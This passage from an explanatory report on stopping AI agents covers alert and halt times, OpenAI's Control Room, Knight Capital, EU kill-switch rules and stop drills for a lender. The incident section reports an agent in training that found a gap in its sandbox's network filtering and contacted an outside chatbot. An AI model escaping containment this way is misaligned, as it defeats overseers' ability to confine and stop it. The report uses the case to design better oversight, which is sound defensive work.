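When a fault is subtle, nearly all the time needed to stop the agent goes to detecting the fault. An agent that miscalculates fees at its normal pace will take 1,800 actions if nobody notices for two working days, so stopping it 35 seconds faster makes no practical difference.

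### OpenAI's 35 seconds and Microsoft's draft code

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows how long each stage can take. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an agent in training found a gap in the network filtering around its sandbox, the sealed environment it was supposed to stay in. The agent used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert sounded about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and employees shut it down manually roughly 150 minutes after the alert.

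OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule a month earlier. If the rule covers this kind of alert, the stop came about two hours late. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and decided never to resume training the model involved.

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping its research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's number. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier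 permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

If Control Room breaks down, or somebody turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. This "fail-closed" design prevents anyone from keeping a job running by disabling the stop, but a fault in Control Room can halt all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models.

OpenAI described its wider safety measures on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that they include an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

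The 35 seconds cover only the last term in the formula. In the September incident, an order given as soon as the employee acknowledged the alert would have ended the run in under 16 minutes instead of about 162, but detection would still have taken 12 of those minutes. Stopping a model's output does not recall a message it has sent or end a program it has started. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, and the company has separate arrangements for the models it offers to customers. A lender that builds an agent on one of those models therefore needs its own stop mechanism.

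Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its in-house models on 14 September 2026. According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people, and any sub-agents they delegate work to must also honour shutdown instructions. Microsoft opened a six-week consultation and intends to use the revised code to guide development from 2027.

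A model that reliably accepts shutdown would make a typed "stop" more useful, and the clause on sub-agents addresses a real gap. But the code sets an aim for training, so the lender cannot tell from reading it whether a model will comply midway through a long task. The lender should want both a model that complies and a gateway that works even if the model doesn't.

### What trading firms learned from Knight Capital

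Financial firms have a much longer history of having to stop fast software. On 1 August 2012, a fault at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. A setting that activated the new software also activated an old, disused function on that server. The function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling.

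While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight first failed to detect the fault. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the disused function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the system. Staff tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading, and made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began to run the old function too. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders.

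Knight would have lost much less if it had halted trading before looking for the cause. An automatic block at $2 million might have prevented most of the loss without anyone making a decision.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading require many of the controls Knight lacked. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Compliance staff must at all times have either direct access to the kill functionality or contact with someone who does.

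Other provisions apply before anyone presses the button. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the triggering event. Firms must limit the value and volume of orders before sending them. They must also cap how many times a strategy can repeat. Once a strategy reaches that cap, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

Every year, the firm must assess and validate its algorithms, governance and business continuity arrangements. Its risk managers write a report, internal auditors examine it if the firm has them, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

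The lender could copy most of this. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a way to halt high-risk systems safely, but it doesn't set a deadline for alerts or require a yearly test of the stop. But trading rules are an imperfect model. Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse completed trades, just as deleting an agent's unsent letters wouldn't recall those already sent. A computer can easily check an exchange order against a limit because orders have a standard format, whereas a harmful letter may look much like a good one. A yearly assessment is also too infrequent for an agent whose model or tools change every month.

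### Running stop drills

A stop mechanism can go unused for a year and then fail when somebody needs it, as OpenAI's automatic stop did. Stan reports that on 18 September 2026 California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. The lender's tests should cover people as well as software, and five kinds of drill would find most weaknesses.

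1. **Unannounced drills.** A tester makes a copy of the agent misbehave in a sealed version of the lender's systems, with alerts going to the real supervisors. They should know that drills happen but not when. Announced drills are useful for training, but they say little about how quickly anyone notices a fault on a busy Thursday.

2. **Stops at the worst moment.** The tester halts the agent between a debit and the matching credit, halfway through releasing a batch of letters, just after it has created a sub-agent, and during compaction. Each of these moments can leave something unfinished or still running.

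3. **Absent staff.** The alarm sounds while the first supervisor is at lunch and the deputy's phone is off. If nobody responds in time, the software should pause the agent by itself.

4. **Failed components.** The tester disables the alarm, fills up the log storage, or disconnects the gateway from the stop system. The agent should be unable to act whenever the gateway cannot confirm its permission. This drill may also show that several safeguards depend on the same server.

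5. **Restoration from backup.** Staff rebuild the records on a separate machine and compare them with a copy known to be correct. They also confirm that the agent's credentials cannot alter or delete the backups.

Testing on the sealed copy protects borrowers, but the copy may differ from the live system. For example, its tokens may expire sooner. The lender should therefore also pause the live agent occasionally at a quiet hour. The lender can test an immediate cut-off on the live system with one invented account.

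The pass criteria below are a suggestion for the lender, based on its figures in the exposure formula.

| What to measure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Time from the start of the fault to the alarm | 120 seconds or less in at least nine drills out of ten |
| Time from the alarm to a decision | 60 seconds or less, or an automatic pause at 60 seconds |
| Time from the decision to the last action | 35 seconds or less in every drill |
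| Actions by sub-agents, queued jobs or old tokens after the halt | None |
| Transactions that staff cannot account for | None after one hour |
| Reversible actions that rollback restored correctly | All, including records that somebody changed later |
| Time to restore from backup | Four hours or less, with no unexplained differences |
| Stops for false alarms | Few enough that supervisors still respond promptly |

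The lender should record the slowest halt as well as the average. If nine halts take five seconds each and one takes ten minutes, the average is about a minute, but the lender could lose more money during the slow halt than during the other nine together. The lender should also use the payment system's records to time the agent's last action, because a screen may show "stopped" while a sub-agent is still working.

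Twenty successful drills are reassuring, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The lender cannot put its supervisors through hundreds of surprise drills, but it can have software test the gateway, tokens and queues every night, which would give hundreds of results for those parts within a year. After any failure, the agent should stay paused until somebody has repaired the fault and repeated the drill. The lender should also run another round of drills whenever the agent gets a new model, tool or sub-agent.

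### Work that no stop can catch

Some systems act too fast for these measures to prevent large losses. At Knight's average rate, a system would make about 52,000 more trades and lose about $6 million in the 35 seconds that OpenAI allows for halting, even if somebody noticed the fault and decided to stop it immediately. Stopping quickly makes little difference when an action is irreversible. If an agent emails a borrower's medical details to the wrong person, the first email does the harm, and rollback can't undo it.

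Work that involves several agents is harder still to stop. The lender can halt its own agents, but not a debt-advice charity's agent that has already read a false demand and begun to act on it. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that experts doubt a switch is enough to stop a large model, because such models run across data centres built to survive the failure of any one part, and a company may not control all of them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for agents because developers intend them to operate largely without people. They also note that responsibility for an agent is spread across the companies that develop the model, build the system and use it. In an emergency, each company may control only part of the stop mechanism.

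These objections are correct about what a stop can achieve, and the practical reply is to limit what the agent can do before anyone stops it. The exposure formula works in reverse:

highest safe rate = actions the organisation can put right ÷ seconds needed to stop

If the lender's staff can correct 40 accounts in a day and a stop takes 215 seconds, the agent should take no more than about 11 actions a minute. The speed limit in the earlier table comes from this calculation. The payment tool can also have a daily limit on the total it moves, which caps the amount an unnoticed fault can move in a day.

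Delay helps with actions that are hard to reverse. If every outgoing payment waits ten minutes in a queue, the supervisor can stop the agent 215 seconds after a fault begins and cancel all the payments it has wrongly requested. The holding period has to be longer than a realistic detection time, so ten minutes is too short if the fault takes an hour to detect. The lender should require approval for any action it can neither reverse nor hold, or remove the agent's permission to take it. If there are several agents, the limit has to apply to their combined activity, because ten agents that each stay within it can together do ten times the damage.

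Such limits would ruin a trading strategy that depends on reacting in milliseconds, and they could make an agent that defends a network against attackers too slow to be useful. Trading firms accept automatic caps that occasionally block a profitable order, which is reasonable for them because they can measure the loss they avoid. The choice is easier for the lender because few borrowers need a letter within a second. Where speed is the whole reason for using an agent and its mistakes would be permanent, the organisation should restrict it to actions where it can tolerate mistakes, or not deploy it.
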